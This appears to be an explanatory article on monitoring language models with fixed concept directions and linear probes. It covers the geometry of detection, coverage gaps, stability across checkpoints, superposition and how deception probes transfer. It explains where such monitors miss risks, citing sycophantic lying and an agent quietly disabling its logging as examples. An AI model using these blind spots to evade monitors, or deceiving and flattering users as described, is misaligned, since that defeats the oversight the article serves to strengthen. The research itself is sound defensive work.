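# Monitoring AI models with a fixed set of concept directions: coverage and stability

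## What a concept direction is and how it serves as a monitor

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, each of which marks a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A concept direction, also called a concept vector or feature vector, is a vector in that space that represents a named idea, such as deception or harmfulness. Researchers compute it from examples of the idea. A developer can then measure how far the model's internal numbers lie along that direction while the model runs, and raise an alarm when the value gets too high. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call classifiers of this family a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Developers usually choose a few concepts by hand and leave the directions unchanged afterwards. The list may leave out a risk, and a direction may stop representing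 its original idea.

### Activations and the residual stream

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives each token a starting vector (its embedding) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the vector, computing something and adding the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

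An activation here is the list of numbers that the model computes at one token and one layer. A 500-token prompt in a 30-layer model therefore yields 15,000 activations from the residual stream alone, and anyone building a monitor has to decide which to examine.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. An engineer could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. A single coordinate, such as the 412th, therefore need not mean anything by itself. If a concept is represented in this space, a direction that mixes many coordinates is more likely to represent it.

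### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though the same step led from female to male in both pairs. A 2022 paper by Elhage and others put the claim in its modern form, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

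*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the hypothesis's claim that the model stores features linearly from its claim that a linear readout can recover them. A monitor built on a direction depends mainly on the second claim.

The hypothesis that features are directions is false as a claim about all features. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle. There is plenty of evidence that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute this weaker claim, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. They propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one definition of the feature and one dataset at a time.

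A small change in how a concept is defined can change how accurately a direction detects it. Nanda and colleagues tested a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to tell black stones from white ones in its activations reached 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. The data matter as much. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. A developer who monitors with a direction depends on all four conditions and needs new evidence if any of them changes.

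Lee and colleagues also distinguish between information that is present in a model's activations and information that the model uses. A classifier that detects deception in the activations shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene, most often by steering, which means adding a concept direction to the activations and observing whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the information, as long as the correlation between the activations and the concept lasts.

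### From contrasting examples to a direction

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. Their method is typical of how concept directions are found. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied it, with small changes, to models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants.

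They begin with contrast. For the trait "evil" they write one prompt that draws the trait out and one that suppresses it, and the model continues both. One test situation concerns a neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside; the evil answer keeps the cash. Twenty situations and five phrasings of the instruction give 100 answers per trait. A second language model then grades each answer from 0 to 100, once for whether it expresses the intended trait and once for whether it makes sense, and the researchers discard whatever falls short on either scale. Next comes the choice of place. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use layer 16 or layer 20, because earlier work had found the middle-to-late layers most effective for steering, and they average the activations over all the tokens of an answer. The last step is a subtraction:

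direction = (mean activation on evil answers) − (mean activation on harmless answers)

This is the difference in means. It involves no training in the machine-learning sense, only averages.

The main alternative is a probe, a classifier, usually linear, that turns an activation into a score for a concept. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) gives a typical construction. For each concept, Duan takes up to 1,000 labeled prompts, half of them positive where the data allow, and sets aside 30% for testing. The probe takes as input the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. The weights form a vector, so a linear probe contains a concept direction too. After training, Duan alters the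 model but leaves the probe unchanged, which makes it a frozen probe.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hundreds of concepts. It scored both by scaling the direction to length one and taking its dot product with the activation, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With 144 training examples per concept, difference in means was among the best detectors tested. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate, nonlinear method to find directions and needed as few as 64 labeled prompts. Directions are therefore easy to make, which partly explains why there are so many.

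Each token in a text can have its own score, so a monitor needs a rule for combining them. Duan uses only the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues take the highest score in the text. The simplest probe described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores, so one harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless document may barely raise the result.

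### From a direction to an alarm

To turn scores into a monitor, the developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any case that scores at or above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

An example in two dimensions shows the whole procedure. Suppose that activations on harmless prompts scatter around the point (1,1) and activations on harmful prompts around (3,2), with random noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The difference in means is (3,2) − (1,1) = (2,1). Its length is √5, or about 2.24, so the score of an activation (x,y) is

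score = (2x + y) / 2.24

Harmless prompts score 1.34 on average along the direction, and harmful ones score 3.58. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the two means are 2.24 standard deviations apart.

The most common summary of such a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, the harmful score minus the harmless score has a mean of 2.24 and a standard deviation of √2, which gives an AUROC of about 0.94, a value most people would consider good.

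To flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the monitor needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean score, at 3.67. This is slightly higher than the harmful prompts' average score of 3.58, so the monitor catches about 46% of them. If the developer accepts 5% false positives, the threshold drops to 2.99 and the monitor catches about 72%. The AUROC is 0.94 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold.

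Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day, so requiring that rate is less strict than it may look.

Real monitors show the same gap between AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that combined activations with the visible text. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected 64% of them at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. A second monitor, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey instructions that an attacker had planted in its data, had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold. Gao treats this last result with caution because the plan called for at least 40 such cases, but the two missing cases are unlikely to explain why the monitor detected none.

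*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in tool-using agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detects 56.8% of falsified runs when 2% of neutral turns trigger it, and 18.9% when the limit is 1%. With bell-shaped noise, as in the two-dimensional example, the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 71% at 1% false positives. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms by turn and detections by run. Still, it suggests that the two-dimensional example may overstate how well real monitors work, because a few harmless cases with extreme scores raise the threshold but barely change the AUROC.

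The example is also simple because its noise is equal in all directions, so difference in means and logistic regression agree on the best direction. If the noise in the first coordinate had a standard deviation of 2 instead, the two methods would give different directions. The difference in means would still be (2,1), but a logistic probe with plenty of data would settle near (1,2), since the second coordinate would be the more reliable one. The probe would reach an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the difference in means. The two directions would be 37° apart, although both come from the same data and have the same name.

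### Why developers read activations at all

The most obvious reason to monitor with a probe is its low cost. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the conversation, and Kramár and colleagues note that one about as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of running the system. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. In Wu and Wei's experiments, a simple linear probe on a model with 7 billion parameters has 3,584 weights, so computing a score takes only a few thousand multiplications. Google uses probes in Gemini partly because of this kind of saving.

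The other attraction is access to the model's internal state. Duan stresses that text filters cannot detect what happens inside the model before it answers. A model might one day plan something harmful while writing harmless text, and developers hope its activations would reveal the plan.

Gao points out, however, that a model's activations are determined by its input text. Strictly speaking, they add no information given the complete text, and a sufficiently powerful reader of the text could do as well. Activations are still convenient because the model has already done work that a small text classifier would have to repeat.

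In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much monitors gain from the activations of the original run. The monitors had to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or a planted instruction. Some used the original activations. Others used activations from the same model processing an altered version of the exchange, with the text paraphrased, the formatting changed or an introductory note added. Monitors using the original activations did better in every comparison, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the strongest alternative. Their advantage was larger on examples where a paraphrase changed the model's behavior, which is where one would expect the details of the original run to matter. These monitors were LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a model with little compute by adding small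 low-rank changes to its weights. The figure may not carry over exactly to linear probes. Still, it suggests that for the behaviors people test today, the small amount of compute that activation monitors need is a stronger argument for them than their access to the original computation.

### What a short list looks like

Interest in reading safety-relevant ideas from activations grew after *Representation Engineering* (2023), which used honesty as its main example and also looked for a consistent internal concept of harmfulness. In 2024, researchers studied a direction for refusal. Work on persona vectors in 2025 centered on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers have used such vectors to steer models, watch for changes during fine-tuning and filter training data.

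Duan's benchmark has four monitors. The harmfulness monitor checks for harmful requests, and the privacy monitor checks for personal information. The high-stakes monitor separates serious situations from trivial ones on the same topics. The refusal monitor distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them.

Both lists are reasonable, but they hardly overlap, and neither has a separate entry for deception. The method doesn't determine which concepts to include, so researchers choose them based on the data at hand and the problems they have in mind that year. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, kept evil and sycophancy for their study, dropped hallucination, and added impoliteness and humor.

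Lists that include the same concept can still define it differently. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as agreeing regardless of correctness. Wu and Wei label an exchange as sycophantic when the assistant agrees with a false claim. Lavish praise for a good poem would count under the first definition but not the third. An operator who sees "sycophancy" on a dashboard can't tell from the label which of these the monitor measures.

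### Coverage and four kinds of stability

Wu and Wei remark that developers must retrain a probe each time they release a new model or want to monitor a new area of harm. A new area of harm raises the question of coverage, which is the share of relevant risks that would move at least one of the monitored scores. A risk can be covered without being on the list by name. For example, a direction for harmfulness may well respond to some kinds of fraud. The developer has to test whether it also responds to an agent that quietly disables its own logging, but such tests can't be run for risks that nobody has thought of.

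A direction can be stable across models in two senses, in that a fresh estimate on the new model points the same way or that the old direction still separates harmful from harmless cases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the direction for harmful requests turned by up to 35° in successor models, while the old probe ranked cases about as well as before. Detection rates at a given threshold can fall more than ranking quality does. If the harmful mean in the two-dimensional example moved so that the true direction lay 35° away from the monitored one, the AUROC would fall from 0.94 to 0.90, but the share of harmful cases caught at 1% false positives would fall from 46% to 31%.

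Stability also depends on what changes. The smallest change is a new sample, which uses different examples of the same kind of text, with the same model and concept. If two such samples give very different directions, the estimate was mostly noise, and later care can't fix it.

In a new context, the inputs change while the model and the direction stay the same. Prompts may get longer, conversations may run over many turns, or an attacker may disguise a request. Kramár and colleagues found that moving from short to long inputs was alone enough to make existing probes perform worse.

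A new checkpoint, which is a saved state of a model's weights at one point in training, changes the model itself. A model in service may go through several checkpoints. Post-training turns a pretrained (base) model into an assistant, and developers may then fine-tune it or compress it to save memory. The new version's layers and dimensions still correspond to the old one's, so a frozen probe keeps producing scores without an error message, even if they are no longer meaningful.

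Separately trained models lack even that correspondence. They can represent the same information in differently rotated coordinates, or in spaces of different size, where a dot product with the old direction is undefined. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to solve this problem by describing each activation through its relation to a shared set of reference examples (600 training prompts in one of its experiments) and training the probe on those relations instead of the raw coordinates.

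## What geometry says a few directions can register

When a conversation turns harmful, the model's activations change. A monitor that takes the dot product of the activations with a fixed direction detects only the part of the change along that direction. The perpendicular part doesn't affect the score, however large it is. This is true of every linear probe and every difference in means, no matter how good the training examples were. How much of the change the monitors miss depends on the angles between their directions and the changes that real risks cause, and those angles can only be measured by experiment.

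### How much of a shift reaches the score

Suppose that activations on harmless text scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that some risk moves them by 3 standard deviations. Write c for the cosine of the angle between this shift and the monitored direction. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The risk then raises the average score by 3c. With the threshold again set for 1% false positives, at 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, the monitor catches this share of the risky cases:

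share caught = Φ(3c − 2.33)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

| Cosine | Angle | Shift in the score | Caught at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 3.00 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 41° | 2.25 | 47% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.50 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 76° | 0.75 | 6% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 120° | −1.50 | under 0.01% | 0.14 |

At a cosine of 0.5, half of the shift reaches the score, but the monitor misses almost three quarters of the risky cases it would catch at a cosine of 1, because the threshold is far above the mean score of harmless cases. At a cosine of 0, the monitor flags risky cases as often as harmless ones. A negative cosine is worse, because the risk lowers the score and makes risky cases look unusually safe.

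These numbers depend on the assumptions. A larger shift makes up for a smaller cosine, so a shift of 6 standard deviations at a cosine of 0.5 gives the same 75% as a shift of 3 at a cosine of 1. A risk could also spread the scores out without moving their mean. If it doubled their standard deviation, the monitor would catch about 12% even at a cosine of 0. If the noise differs between directions, the formula holds only after rescaling the coordinates to make the noise equal in every direction.

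### Counting dimensions

The cosine is unknown for an unstudied risk, so one might start by treating the risk's shift as a random direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, each dimension accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of a random vector's squared length. Ten perpendicular directions therefore account for 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the squared length, which corresponds to about 5% of the length. If the shift is 3 standard deviations, only about 0.15 standard deviations lie along the ten monitored directions. Even the best combination of the ten monitors' scores would catch about 1.5% of cases at a 1% false positive rate.

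This estimate is too pessimistic, because activations don't fill the space evenly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for a model with 8,192-dimensional activations, measured on texts labeled for truthfulness. If a risk's shift is a random vector within 100 equally noisy dimensions, ten directions capture 10% of its squared length, about forty times the earlier figure.

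The gain in detection is smaller than that suggests. Ten percent of the squared length is 32% of the length, so 0.95 of the original 3 standard deviations remain. The best combination of the ten scores would then catch about 8% of cases, but choosing it requires knowing in advance what the risk looks like. A developer without that knowledge could raise an alarm whenever the sum of the scores' squared deviations from their harmless means is unusually large, which would catch about 2%. For a random shift to have a cosine of about 0.5 with the monitored subspace, the list would need a quarter as many directions as there are dimensions, or 25 for 100 dimensions and 1,024 for 4,096.

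Ying and colleagues also put the link between angles and detection to a direct test. They trained a probe on each of several datasets, tested it on the others, and checked whether the cosine between the two datasets' probes predicted the AUROC. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation. A weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine, accounted for 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

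In this formula, a and b are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much the activations vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one coordinate and 0.1 along another, and the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they look almost opposite, but their weighted cosine is 0.95 because the second coordinate varies so little that both scores depend mostly on the first.

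Angles predict how well a probe transfers when they are measured relative to the variation in the data. But this calculation requires activations from the new risk and a probe trained on it, and a developer has neither for a risk that nobody has thought of. Geometry proves that any short list of linear monitors will miss some shifts, and it shows how much performance a probe loses at a given angle, but it can't show which angle a real risk has.

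### Related concepts share directions

Real risks are unlikely to be random vectors. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Each direction was a difference in means over ten pairs of antonyms. If the 32 directions were perpendicular, the three dimensions that account for the most variation among them would account for 9.4% of it. Those three dimensions accounted for more than 33% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and more than 45% in one with 3 billion.

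The overlap between directions also affects the models' outputs. Steering a word toward "beautiful" changed how a model rated it on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosines between the directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that auditing models could become simpler if true–false, good–bad, safe–dangerous and similar features lie in a small shared subspace.

Overlap between concepts is a better reply to the dimension count than low effective dimensionality. If an unlisted risk had a third of its squared length in three monitored dimensions, the best combination of three scores would catch about 28% of cases with a shift of 3 standard deviations. But the study used everyday adjectives from a psychological survey, and most of the variation in the larger model lay outside the three shared dimensions. The strongest of these dimensions corresponds closely to positive versus negative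 evaluation. A risk that the model represents as bad may well register there, but an agent quietly copying files to the wrong place may not if the model treats the step as routine. Shared directions also make alarms less specific, since a monitor labeled "deception" may partly respond to unpleasantness in general.

### Superposition

If a model gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, it could store only as many features as it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more by letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers have produced superposition in toy networks, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

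*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* works out the mathematics. Suppose that an activation is a sum of feature vectors a_j, each multiplied by the value z_j of its feature in the text. A probe b_i for feature i then gives the score

b_i · activation = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ z_j (b_i · a_j), summed over all j other than i

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other features. The interference stays manageable because only a few features are active in any one text. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and each unwanted dot product is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε. The number of dimensions needed for m features then grows roughly as k² log m, so the number of features a model can store and still read with linear probes grows exponentially with its width. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation need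 only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

If two features don't occur together, a linear probe for one can respond to the other only through interference. When a model keeps its features easy to read apart, each probe therefore barely responds to features it wasn't built for. Under superposition, detecting the listed concepts more cleanly means picking up less of the unlisted ones by accident.

A probe's response to another feature depends on the dot product between the probe and that feature's vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives an example in which the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, but the cat probe does not respond to happiness at all because it is perpendicular to the happy vector. A deception probe may therefore fail to detect fraud even if the vectors for deception and fraud point in similar directions.

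Sparse features can also share a dimension in ways that prevent any linear probe from separating them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features in a single dimension, where every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of that variance as the features become rarer. So a model could hold information about a risk that a dot product can't extract.

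*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that its toy networks arrange features that tend to occur together so that their overlap strengthens the signal, forming clusters of related meanings. This makes a monitor more likely to cover risks that often accompany a listed one. But sharing a subspace doesn't guarantee a higher score. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes five features in three dimensions, where rock, paper and scissors share one subspace and heads and tails share another, perpendicular one. If rock, paper and scissors sit at equal angles in a plane, each has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two. A monitor for "rock" would then give a lower score when "paper" appears and wouldn't respond to "heads". Adding a second direction in the plane would let the developer detect rock, paper and scissors, but not heads or tails.

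### Measuring whether a list is complete

Instead of counting dimensions, one can ask whether the scores on a list contain enough information to reproduce a decision. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a number. They take a trained classifier and keep only the concept scores at one of its layers. A small network then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from those scores, and the rest of the classifier processes the result. The completeness score compares the accuracies:

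completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

The first accuracy is defined as the best that any rebuilding method could achieve. If the full model reaches 90%, guessing gives 50%, and the concept scores allow at most 70%, completeness is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5.

An extreme example from Yeh and colleagues shows why a list can't be judged one concept at a time. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the answer, so the completeness score is 0. Adding the last concept raises the score to 1. Yeh and colleagues also warn that ten concepts may each strongly influence a model's output and still be insufficient together. Risks can likewise depend on a combination of concepts. Deleting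 a database may be harmful or routine depending on who authorized it, so a list that covers destructive actions but not authorization is often not enough to tell which it is.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved a bound that links completeness to reconstruction. Let L be the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the activations. The error in recovering the output from the concepts is then at most L times the error in reconstructing the activations, so perfect reconstruction guarantees that the concepts are complete. Ten directions will usually reconstruct the activations poorly, so the bound guarantees little for them, although they might still be sufficient for a particular decision.

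To apply the idea to a monitor, a developer would replace the classifier's decisions with labels that mark each case as harmful or harmless. Yeh and colleagues note that their score can also measure how well concepts explain a dataset without reference to a model. A high score would show that the list covers the harms in that dataset, weighted by how often they occur. The list could miss a rare harm with little effect on the score, and a new harm that isn't in the dataset wouldn't affect it.

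### Why behavior does not fix a direction

Monitoring with even a well-chosen list of directions requires assuming that each direction represents the concept it is named for. Researchers often support this assumption by steering. If adding a vector makes a model more formal, they take the vector to represent formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't follow, because infinitely many vectors can have the same effect.

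Their proof makes three assumptions. Small changes in the activations must have roughly linear effects on the output, the prompts must be varied enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and steering at the chosen layer must have some effect. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to the activations changes the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, by about αJv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, converts small changes in activations into changes in logits. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

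J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

To this approximation, adding any multiple of v₀ to v changes its direction but not how it steers the model. In the simplest case, an activation has three coordinates and the output depends on only the first two, so observing the output can't determine the third coordinate of v.

The argument requires that such a v₀ exists and that the same v₀ works for every prompt, even though J changes with the prompt. Neither is guaranteed. A model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 dimensions has enough outputs for every direction to affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite the low effective dimensionality of activations. Over 200 prompts, they counted 57 to 63 dimensions with noticeable variation out of 4,096 in a Llama model, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But the directions in which activations vary need not be the ones that affect the output,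 and they acknowledge that they didn't verify the match. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can also show at most 199 dimensions of variation in any model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as a difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts. They then added to v a random perpendicular vector of length one and steered the model with the sum. Classifiers rated the answers to 100 new prompts. Over ten random vectors per trait, the ratings differed from those under v alone by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

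However, the classifiers may have missed real changes. In a separate test, the researchers made the perpendicular vector as long as v and compared the logits directly. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, v moved them by 113.1 and the perpendicular vector by another 118.2. The two interventions therefore produced clearly different outputs, even though their ratings for the trait were similar.

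Other results are mixed. With 50 random perpendicular vectors per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. In a test across different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. They may be right, but classifiers that noisy are also weak evidence of equivalence elsewhere. The experiments support the conclusion that a successful steering test doesn't identify a unique direction, but they don't establish that most of the activation space has no effect on behavior.

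The ambiguity is less serious for monitoring. Steering with v depends on Jv, while a monitor's score is the dot product of v with the activation, so adding v₀ can change the score even when it leaves the steering effect unchanged. A developer can measure on labeled activations which version better separates harmful from harmless cases, and if several do so equally well, any of them will work. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between detecting and steering. Most of the features they extracted tracked a single concept, but steering with one feature often changed several concepts.

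The ambiguity can still cause problems in new contexts. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the earlier two-dimensional example, whose monitor lies along (2, 1), and this coordinate is constant in all the test data. The tests then can't distinguish a monitor along (2, 1, 0) from one along (2, 1, 1), since both catch 46% at 1% false positives. If the third coordinate varies in a new context with a standard deviation of 2, unrelated to harm, the first monitor still catches 46%, but the second catches about 25%, even after the developer resets its threshold.

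Further assumptions can make directions unique, or statistically identifiable. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that one can recover concept directions, up to their order and scale, from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. The concepts must be linear in the activations, the pairs must vary enough that no two concepts always change together, and the method must explain each difference with as few concepts as possible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which also relies on sparsity, shows that under its conditions any equally efficient alternative to the true set of features must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an input. A difference in means for one concept has no such guarantee, because it doesn't account for the other concepts.

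### The choice of opposite

A difference in means is computed from two sets of examples, and the concept's name usually describes only one of them. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the pair "king" and "queen" can stand for male and female, for words beginning with k and q, or for neighboring cards in a deck. They also allow the negative examples to be either opposites of the concept or neutral text, so the same name can refer to different contrasts.

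One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's prompt pairs for formality contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend about the quarter. The resulting direction may represent the difference between email and texting, or between colleagues and friends, as well as formality. For truthfulness, they contrast an accurate summary with made-up details, so a developer worried about misleading omissions would need a different contrasting prompt.

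A deception direction can depend heavily on what deception is contrasted with. In the two-dimensional example, if the cases around (3, 2) are deceptive answers and those around (1, 1) are honest ones, the direction is (2, 1). If the contrast is instead fiction, which is untrue but deceives nobody, and its mean is (3, 0), the direction is (0, 2), 63° from the first. With thresholds set to flag 1% of honest answers, the direction based on honest answers catches 46% of deceptive ones and the direction based on fiction catches 9%. But the first also flags 16% of fiction, while the second flags almost none. Neither is the true deception direction, and a developer has to choose between them according to what text the monitor must distinguish from deception.

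Ying and colleagues tested a contrast that reverses the usual link between lying and falsehood. They asked a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements, and they labeled the true statements as lies. A probe trained on this contrast had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which means it tended to rank them backwards. Its training labels were "honest" and "lying", the same as for the other probes.

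## Transfer experiments on truth and deception

A developer who trains a deception probe needs examples of deception, and the easiest to get come from a model told to state false facts. In deployment, the probe will also need to detect other forms, such as a model agreeing with a user's mistake or denying that it knows something dangerous. Transfer experiments measure how well a probe detects forms of deception it wasn't trained on. Researchers train a probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on all of them, which gives a square table with one row per training set and one column per test set. The diagonal cells show results on new examples from the probe's own dataset, and so whether a linear probe can detect that form of deception at all. The other cells show how well the probe detects a different form. The table need not be symmetric, since a probe trained on fraud may detect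 flattery even if a probe trained on flattery misses fraud.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, filled in such a table for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five of the six datasets come from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models told in various situations. In the sixth, the same statements appear with instructions to be honest and with instructions to be dishonest. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the datasets they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 off-diagonal cells were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Two common explanations for such a drop are that the model has no general representation of deception, and that it has one but the training data are too narrow to pick it out.

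### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues designed their study of truthfulness to decide between these explanations. They used five types of truth: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Paris is the capital of France"), logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. For each of the first four, a language model wrote about 1,200 statements, half of them false. The researchers presented each statement as the model's answer to a user's request for a fact. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset of short descriptions of actions, each answered with "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

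They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. In the matching honest case, the expert favored the model's original answer, and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B switched in 8.5% of cases. In the other, expectation-inverted dataset, the user asks for false statements, and true ones count as lies.

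The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation at layer 33. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and other settings that gave the best transfer among the truth types, so their results for those types are probably slightly better than they would have been with settings fixed in advance.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes transferred well among the five truth types, and one trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and probes from earlier studies failed too. The sycophancy probe also transferred poorly to the truth types, scoring 0.60 on definitional statements. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't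 prove that the model lacks a general direction.

The format of the sycophancy examples may have contributed to the 0.55. The truth probes were trained on single-sentence facts, while the sycophancy examples contain a biography, a hard science question and an answer that names a letter. A probe could fail on that format even without sycophancy. Testing the probes on ordinary wrong answers to the same questions, without the expert, would show how much the format matters.

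### What the weighted cosine explains

The plain cosine between most pairs of truth probes was close to zero, even for pairs that transferred almost perfectly, so a low cosine did not show that the model stores unrelated notions of truth. The Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, tracked transfer much more closely.

Because it depends on the test data, the same two probes can agree on one dataset and disagree on another. Take probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their plain cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Suppose the two coordinates vary independently in the test data, with variances of 100 and 1. Multiplying each term by the variance of its coordinate gives

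(100 × 1 − 1 × 4) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 4) = 96/104 = 0.92

The two probes rank these cases almost identically. On a second dataset, where both coordinates have variance 1, the result is again −0.6, and the probes mostly disagree.

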